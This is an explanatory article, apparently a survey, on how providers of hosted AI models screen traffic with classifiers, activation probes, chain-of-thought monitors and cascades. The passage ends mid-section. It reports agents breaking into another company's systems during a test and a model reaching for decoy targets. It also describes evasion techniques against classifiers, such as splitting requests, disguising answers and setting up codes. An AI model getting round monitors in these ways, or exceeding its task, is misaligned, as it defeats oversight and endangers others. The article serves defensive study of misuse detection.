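# How providers of hosted AI models detect misuse with request classifiers and chain-of-thought monitoring

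## What can the provider of a hosted model see, and where can it step in?

A hosted AI model runs on the servers of its provider, usually the laboratory that trained it. People reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests and receive answers. Every request and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect the traffic and block, interrupt or later investigate what looks harmful.

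Providers do this above all to prevent severe misuse, a user's deliberate use of a model to cause great harm. Most of the published work concerns cyberattacks and weapons: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. The cyber danger is no longer hypothetical. In late 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disrupted an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had set Claude Code, its coding agent, to work on the intrusions, and according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, the model carried out most of the operation on its own. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to act over many steps.)

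### Why refusals were not enough

The most familiar safeguard is built into the model through refusal training, in which a laboratory trains it to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to help anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind added separate monitors because current training does not make refusals robust enough.

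Anthropic had reached a similar point in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, and it expected that they would need a jailbreak to get that help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers the company deployed with the model in response, which at first covered only biological weapons.

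OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how badly refusals can fail under attack. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against its models with the production monitors switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 5.8% of the prompts on high-risk biology and 59% of those on cyberattacks, while Astra refused 97.3% and 91.5%. The comparison favours Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier models, and Sol's scores do not reflect how it handles ordinary traffic. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the gain is probably more than memorisation. Even so, about one in twelve of the cyberattack prompts got past Astra's refusals, and attackers can try more than once.

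OpenAI kept its monitors. It also trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make the two less likely to fail on the same inputs, since a second layer that failed wherever the first did would add very little protection.

Experts told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time, often fails, and would require repeated help from a model. This gives the provider many chances to notice an attacker. It also means that a single leaked fact matters less than a sustained run of good answers, and Anthropic says its added protections are not meant to stop someone from learning the chemical formula of sarin.

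### The path of one request

A user might ask a coding agent to find a flaw in server software and write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A hospital's security engineer testing her own systems and an intruder could both make this request in the same words.

The first information a provider has is the account. Before the model produces anything, the provider can decide what the customer may ask for, based on a verified identity, an approved purpose or past behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% when it ran with Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor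 them.

The provider can next check the request itself, using a request classifier, a separate model that scores the incoming text for harm in real time. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the category of threat and can block the response. The fast classifier would flag the exploit request no matter who sent it. An input check built with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for such checks, can also rewrite a request or mask sensitive data in it, according to documentation quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

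While the model processes the request, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. Kramár and colleagues take them from a layer in the middle of Gemini. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Their probes screen requests, but a provider can also run probes while the model generates its answer. In OpenAI's higher-risk uses, when the activations suggest that Astra may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the stream to the user and a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume.

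Many current models then write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. For the exploit request, this might include a plan of attack and a guess at who owns the server. A chain-of-thought monitor checks the reasoning for signs of harmful intent or action. OpenAI's monitor for Astra checks it together with the agent's actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. This monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step before it happens. It can pause or end a conversation automatically, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur first. When API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one history or pause the work.

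An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to run a command, open a page or change a file. NeMo Guardrails has a class of checks for tool inputs and outputs. OpenAI's real-time biological safeguards for GPT-5's thinking models scanned tool calls as well as user messages and final output, according to *Exstill* (2026), a processor-design paper that surveys how large providers screen traffic. For the exploit request, tool calls may be the most telling point on the route, because the engineer and the intruder typed the same sentence, but the engineer's agent runs the program against a test copy while the intruder's runs it against somebody else's live server.

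The user receives the answer a few words at a time, and a classifier can score it as it is generated. The output classifier in Anthropic's original design scores each token and halts generation as soon as the score crosses a set limit, but the user will already have seen the text before that point. A newer type, the exchange classifier, evaluates the answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic runs a probe that needs little compute over all traffic and sends only what the probe flags to a stronger check that includes an exchange classifier.

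The provider may still have the logs after the model answers. Offline monitors read these stored conversations while no user is waiting, so they can be larger and more accurate, but they run too late to stop the answer. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers missed and to estimate how often those classifiers block harmless work. Zhang and colleagues introduce self-assessment, which runs just after the response. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude briefly assesses whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, and how urgently a human should review it.

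Some business customers buy the service on the condition that the provider keeps no logs. Anthropic has begun to work around this with a public beta that flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

### Models that users run themselves

Almost none of this applies to an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer then has no accounts, requests or logs to inspect. Users don't need a jailbreak to get past the request classifier, because they can run the model without it.

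GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data;
- training after that stage, including refusal training;
- monitoring;
- access control;
- evaluations before release.

When a model's weights are published, the only safeguards they carry are data filtering and refusal training, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Data filtering is probably harder to undo, since the user would have to supply the missing knowledge. Evaluations can inform the decision to publish, but they don't limit what people do with the model afterwards.

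A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers' traffic like any other provider, but a customer it blocks can download the same model and keep using it without the monitors. Theft of a closed model would have a similar result, because a thief with a working copy could run it without the provider's classifiers. This is one reason to read the half of Anthropic's 2025 report on classifiers and monitoring together with the half on protecting the weights.

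### Misuse and misalignment

The danger can come from the model as well as the user. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its instructions, whether or not a malicious person is involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names both misuse and misalignment as routes to severe cyber harm and requires safeguards for each. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about misalignment. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI later built decoy targets into the hardest tasks from that test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the runs, and Astra in none.

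An exploit aimed at a hospital's server looks much the same in the tool calls whether an attacker ordered it or the agent strayed from a harmless task. One monitor that reads tool calls may therefore be able to detect both misuse and misalignment, but OpenAI runs a separate monitor for each on Astra. The misuse monitor checks whether content violates policy, while the misalignment monitor, the one that reads the chain of thought, checks whether the agent has gone beyond what the user asked.

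Misuse also needs a different remedy from misalignment. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get to review the action and resume. That is sensible when the user is the one being harmed, but it is useless against an attacker. Good results from OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor also would not show that it catches malicious users, because their agents may be doing exactly as they are told. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of several companies' safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends screening the reasoning for misuse as well.

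### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. If 100 conversations are harmful and it flags 80, its recall is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so flagging 100 out of 10,000 harmless conversations gives a rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, and 94% of the high-priority ones. They counted a conversation as potentially harmful when a stronger classifier had flagged it, so harm that both systems missed does not lower the reported recall.

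Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider has to choose a threshold above which it will act. For the probes on Gemini, the rule is to flag a request when

$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau$$

Here $X$ stands for the request's activations, $f$ for the probe, and $b$ for a constant fixed in training. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

Suppose a classifier screens 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones in a day. At a threshold of 0.9, it might flag 6 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. At 0.5, it might flag 9 and 30, which raises recall from 60% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 3%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and it adds both correct flags and false alarms because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because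 harmful prompts in that area closely resemble valuable defensive ones. When they set their thresholds, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic, which vastly outnumbers attacks.

Tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, show a similar trade-off. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Both the model and its safeguards had changed, so a lower threshold may not be the cause, but the effect on legitimate biologists is the same either way. OpenAI said before the launch that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

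A threshold chosen in testing may also perform differently in deployment. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) stresses calibration, the match between a classifier's scores and the actual frequency of harm. If a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm, a provider that sets its threshold by that score may exceed its limit on false alarms.

A fixed test set also can't reproduce the way attackers change their inputs until something works, so providers commission red-teaming, which is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard. Before launching Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic used its classifiers to guard an older model and offered rewards to anyone who could get past them on a set of test questions. It did this through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. This and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic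 found remedies.

Participants in that contest were trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker can reuse across most harmful requests in a field. If a red-teamer puts 20 different forbidden questions into the same block of text, one at a time, and gets full answers to 12, the result counts as universal under some definitions but not others. Anthropic reserves its most serious label for techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on the majority of questions in a domain, so 12 out of 20 would qualify. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one domain, which would take 16. OpenAI's testers also measure how much a jailbreak damages the model's abilities, because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer refuses but can't do the work. Whether testers report zero universal jailbreaks therefore depends on the definition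 they use as well as how hard they tried.

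## How does a classifier judge a request or an answer?

A provider can define what counts as harmful for a classifier in two ways. A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives a written policy along with each text it judges. A trained classifier learns the distinction from thousands of examples labelled harmful or harmless, usually in a single domain such as chemical weapons. Its input may never include the policy used to label those examples.

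The difference between prompted and trained classifiers matters most when the policy changes. To start blocking questions about some laboratory technique, a provider can add a paragraph to a prompted classifier's policy and use it the same day, but with a trained classifier it has to produce new examples and retrain.

### Giving a model the policy

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an early classifier that takes its policy as part of its input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that companies' existing tools for moderating online posts each enforced one fixed policy. None of them distinguished between a user asking for something and a model supplying it.

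Each time Llama Guard runs, it receives a numbered list of harm categories that describes what is and isn't allowed in each. It also receives the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, and a format for the verdict. The first word of its reply is "safe" or "unsafe", and a provider can use the probability of that word as a score and set a threshold on it. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

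Llama Guard combines the two designs, because Meta also trained it on labelled examples. The company's red-teamers labelled 13,997 requests and their answers, and Meta used three quarters of them for training. The researchers wanted the model to apply any policy it received, even one that differed from Meta's, so in some examples they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". A plan for a burglary, say, is unsafe under a policy that covers crime but safe under one that covers only self-harm. Only 166 of the requests fell into the category for guns, explosives, and biological and chemical weapons, so Llama Guard was not a specialised defence against severe misuse.

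In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that reason in writing about how a policy applies before they give a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are public versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, and for cases where examples are scarce and a slow verdict is acceptable. After launching a model, the company often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns about the risks in real traffic.

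### Training a classifier from written rules

Hand-labelled examples about chemical weapons are hard to collect because few people can tell a dangerous answer from a merely technical one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had language models write the examples instead.

The process starts with a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful side covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harmless side lists topics such as school chemistry, cooking and batteries. It also lists hacking and counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

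Adding examples based on the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier trained without them gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions. The provider then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, which lets more attacks through.

Next, a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to answer anything, wrote requests for the categories in the rules and then harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they added harmless material from contractors.

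They then trained two classifiers. The request classifier receives the whole input inside a template that breaks off in mid-sentence, and the words it predicts next give the verdict. The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to judge an answer that isn't finished. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

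$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y, p_k)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from $y$. It equals $-\log p_k$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one. The first term keeps training the model on ordinary text prediction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

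By the last part of training, $p_k$ is the highest score that any token in the answer has received so far. This matches how the provider uses the classifier. If the provider stops any answer that scores above 0.8, and the first four tokens would score 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the answer stops at the third token regardless of the fourth token's score. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer, so the researchers phased it in.

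The output classifier never receives the user's request, so the researchers trained the request classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the subject.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested this method on two systems, and their best-known figures come from different systems. People attacked one of them, a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had tuned this prototype for robustness with little regard for convenience, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

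Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level, so they would count as universal jailbreaks if the definition required only a majority. No report contained more than five answers with the full detail of an unguarded model's. Some of the highest-scoring reports did well because the automatic grading rewarded long answers, even when much of the content was irrelevant.

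The contest also exposed a programming error. The system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, which made one report at first seem to contain a complete universal jailbreak.

No provider could sell a service that refused nearly half its traffic, so Sharma and colleagues also built a lighter system that covered only chemical weapons. They trained its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and used them to guard a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On automated attacks that included methods absent from the training data, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In 117 of about 10,000 attacks, harmful content in a streamed answer got through before the output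 classifier stopped it.

These figures are much better for a provider, but the contestants never attacked this system. Its average refusal rate is low, but it refuses chemists more often. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so small models may make them because they understand too little chemistry.

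The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreaks in its own programme, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers later found one in a bug bounty on the first generation. Other developers have nonetheless adopted the method. One example is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier that works in many languages. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described separate monitors on requests and answers as standard for the most advanced models.

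### Judging the answer together with the request

When one classifier checks the request before the model answers and another checks only the answer, neither sees the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by splitting a harmful request so that no part looked dangerous, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless when read alone.

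Anthropic had anticipated some of this and trained the request classifier to block codes. But that defence works only if the classifier recognises the arrangement from the request, before the model has written anything that might reveal it.

The exchange classifier judges the request first. It then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the request still in its input. It can catch the model starting to reassemble a request that was split into pieces, and it can connect strange wording in the answer with the instructions that produced it.

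Llama Guard could already judge an answer together with the user's message. Anthropic's version does this while the user is receiving the answer. It needed no special training, because the researchers took a request classifier trained from Claude Haiku 3.5 and continued running it on the answer. The system stores its computation on the request and reuses it for each new batch of the answer's text.

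To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers for jailbreaks that would work on eight forbidden questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so that neither could score better by refusing more.

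| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative cost of the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

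The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query and refused fewer real requests. The red-teamer who found the one attack that got all eight questions answered estimated that it took 100 hours to find. The four attacks on the older design took an average of 27 hours. The extra 50% in compute is relative to the older classifiers, not the model they guard, and is needed because a Haiku-sized model now reads the answers instead of a smaller one.

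Still, this is weak evidence that the exchange classifier halves the rate of vulnerabilities. If the two systems had the same true rate, chance would favour the exchange classifier by at least this much about one time in four. The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because earlier tests had shown that the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness. But a newer model might refuse more firmly, or be better at understanding a request in a complicated disguise, so it could make a system more or less robust.

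Anthropic's later results make luck a less likely explanation. The company built two systems that used less compute, both based on exchange classifiers, and red-teamers found vulnerabilities in them at a similar or lower rate, although the questions and payments had changed. There is also good reason to expect an improvement, because the classifier now has the information that the disguise was meant to hide. This doesn't help when both the request and the answer look harmless, which can happen when an attacker spreads a project over many separate conversations.

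### What evasion costs the attacker

Disguising a request to fool a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA benchmark, with the questions written plainly and in two evasive formats. The model answered 74.2% of the plain questions correctly, but only 32.3% in one evasive format and 49% in the other. Guessing would have scored about 25%, since each question has four options.

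This limits the danger because a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training often can't tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they suppose that the classifiers let through full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing any one step is then

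$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over ten steps, the chance of success is $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%, compared with about 60% for someone using an unguarded model. Over fifty steps, the researchers estimate that the classifiers make success about 100,000 times less likely. This calculation probably overstates the protection because it assumes a single independent try at each step, while a real attacker who notices a failure can ask again.

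The gap between 32.3% and 49% shows that some disguises reduce a model's ability much less than others. Attackers can keep looking for one that reduces it even less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that they will probably find it. Attackers also may not need to disguise every question, since much of the background to a dangerous project is ordinary science that no classifier should block. Neither of the tested formats made the answer's meaning depend on the request, so the GPQA scores don't show how much ability a model loses under the kind of disguise that the exchange classifier was designed to detect.

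### Do general models or specialised classifiers detect misuse better?

In the 2025 study, researchers compared Anthropic's classifiers, trained from the smaller Haiku model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger general model prompted to do the same task. One version of the prompt let Sonnet reason first, and another gave it 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any prompted version, refused less real traffic and cost less to run.

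*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compares guardrail products that anyone could buy or download with general models that were simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Researchers at the AI safety group CeSIA ran the tests in January and February 2025, and the general models did much better. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction. Some products flagged anything in the format of a known jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

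The comparison was somewhat unfair to products designed to spot jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. CeSIA also couldn't test Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic doesn't make them available to outsiders. The results are therefore evidence against the specialised products on sale at the time, but they provide little evidence about a classifier that a leading laboratory trains from one of its own language models for a single domain.

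CeSIA's tests also support asking for a separate verdict, since a model can evidently classify a request as harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, either answering a request it had classified as harmful or refusing one it had classified as benign.

More recent comparisons are mixed. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that general models with a carefully written prompt outperformed every specialised model in its tests. The best specialised model, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. However, the researchers were proposing the prompted approach themselves, so they had a strong incentive to refine the prompt.

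*BELLS-O* (June 2026), a benchmark, compares specialised classifiers with general models on several tasks. Specialised classifiers matched the best general models at detecting harmful content and were faster. General models were best at detecting jailbreaks, while two dedicated detectors were best at detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching much more. A provider that upgrades its prompted classifier may therefore annoy fewer customers but miss about as many attacks.

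OpenAI's own figures suggest that a general model improves with some training as a classifier. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was trained from, 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. But OpenAI has found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and it suggests training one for the more complex risks.

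A provider facing a new kind of misuse won't have tens of thousands of examples to train on. In May 2026, Martin and Roger tested whether examples from another domain could help, in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They trained Qwen3 models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then gave them a new prompt to spot AI agents doing dangerous things that nobody had asked for. The cyberattack training produced 75% of the improvement that training directly on agent behaviour would have given. Training on chemical weapons examples helped less.

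This transfer is from misuse to misalignment, but both tasks involve computer systems, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained on cyberattacks would recognise a request about nerve agents.

Training on one task also made some models ignore their instructions. A model trained to flag cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In another test, Martin and Roger gave a trained model more conversations about cyberattacks but asked whether the user was French. It still answered "yes" to the harmful ones, a mistake it had not made before the training. If a provider edited the policy of such a classifier, the classifier might continue to block the same content.

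Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both faults but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The study relied mostly on one family of models, so a provider would need to repeat these checks on its own models. But the extra training is easy to test, and it strengthens the case for a hybrid design, in which a general model is trained to classify and still follows the policy in its prompt.

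Such a model still takes a lot of compute to run on everything, so OpenAI runs its fast topic classifier before Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches.

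## How can a provider afford to screen all traffic?

Almost all traffic to a hosted model is harmless, so a provider that runs a capable classifier on every exchange spends most of its screening budget on harmless conversations. A cascade reduces this cost by screening all traffic with a cheap monitor and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.

### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the first stage on an average exchange, $c_2$ the cost of the second stage, and $e$ the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The provider always pays for the first stage but pays for the second only on the escalated share, so the average cost is

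$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. They trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage was an internal model about a third as large and as expensive, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

$$1 + 0.10 \times 3 = 1.3$$

Running the second stage on all traffic would take 3 units of compute, so the cascade, at 1.3 units, reduces compute by a factor of 2.3. The first stage accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or 77%, which matches the paper's figure.

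Anthropic cut the cost of classification by a factor of 5.4 overall compared with its earlier exchange classifier. A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut it by a factor of three without the cascade, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. This is slightly less than the formula predicts, perhaps because the published figures are rounded.

A first stage that escalates 10% of traffic can work well because users don't notice most of its mistakes, whereas one that refused 10% would be useless. The cascade refused 0.036% of real traffic, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

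The second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches $0.95 \times 0.90$, or 85.5%, of attacks. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its red-teaming data and accepted the extra escalations.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so even a system that never escalated anything would be only 23% cheaper. A provider that wants a much lower bill therefore needs a much cheaper first stage.

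### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is cheap because it reads activations that the served model computes anyway. A model such as Claude has dozens of layers, each with its own activations for every token, and Cunningham and colleagues join them into one long list, $\psi_t$, for token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

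$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is the constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score $z_t$ into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 4 becomes 98%, and a score of −4 becomes 2%.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the dimensions the paper gives for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, this comes to about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Because the probe needs so little compute, it can use every layer. In Anthropic's tests, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

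Training the probe is harder because it has to score every token, as Anthropic's first output classifier does, but each training example has only one label. A false alarm on any token blocks the rest of the answer, and in a thousand-token answer there are a thousand places where one can occur.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce these false alarms by averaging the scores over the last $M$ tokens during training:

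$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The window length $M$ is 16 tokens, because more attacks get through when the window is much shorter or much longer. The average becomes high only when the scores stay high for several tokens. For example, if one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem of harmless openings. Suppose two users start with the same question about fermentation, and only one then asks how to grow a pathogen. The shared opening is labeled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. If training weights every token equally, the probe can do no better than score the opening at 50% in both, although nothing in it is dangerous.

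The solution is to give more weight to the tokens that the probe currently scores as most harmful. For an exchange of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

As before, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The formula for $w_t$ is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how even the weights are, but the researchers left it at 1, where it has no effect.

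An exchange might have just three averaged scores: −4 at the opening, 0 in the middle and 4 at the end. The weights are then 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. For a harmful exchange, the loss is about 0.03, because the low opening score hardly counts. With equal weights it would be 1.58, mostly because of that score. For a harmless exchange, the same scores give a loss of 3.96, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm at the end. The probe can therefore give a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange with almost no increase in loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the loss sharply.

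Anthropic's first output classifier was instead trained on the highest score so far. Probes trained that way let through more attacks than probes that combined softmax weighting with averaging.

When the probe runs on live traffic, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average:

$$s_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the newest token contributes half of the running score, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a window would require it to keep the last 16 scores.

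A probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so a provider has to train a new one for each model it releases. The provider doesn't seem to need to retrain the probe when it changes how it runs the model. Providers process requests in batches of different sizes and sometimes store numbers with less precision, which slightly alters the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under such changes and found the differences harmless to probes that read the user's prompt.

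### Combining a probe with a classifier

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a simple probe could perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the served model. Cunningham and colleagues later trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that did better. They compared it with both stages of their cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage model and almost matched the second-stage Haiku 4.5 classifier.

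However, the probe flagged more scientific requests that were harmless, a weakness the 2025 classifiers also had. This is a good reason to use the probe for screening and leave the final decision to something else.

The probe also helps with the final decision. When the researchers averaged its scores with those of the Haiku 4.5 classifier, the pair missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less, because their scores were more closely correlated and they more often missed the same attacks.

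These attacks came from a fixed collection, not from people trying to beat the probe. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best weights for each pair, which usually makes results look better than they are. This probably mattered little for the pair of the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights were close to the best.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

The system that Anthropic developed for real traffic runs a probe on every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

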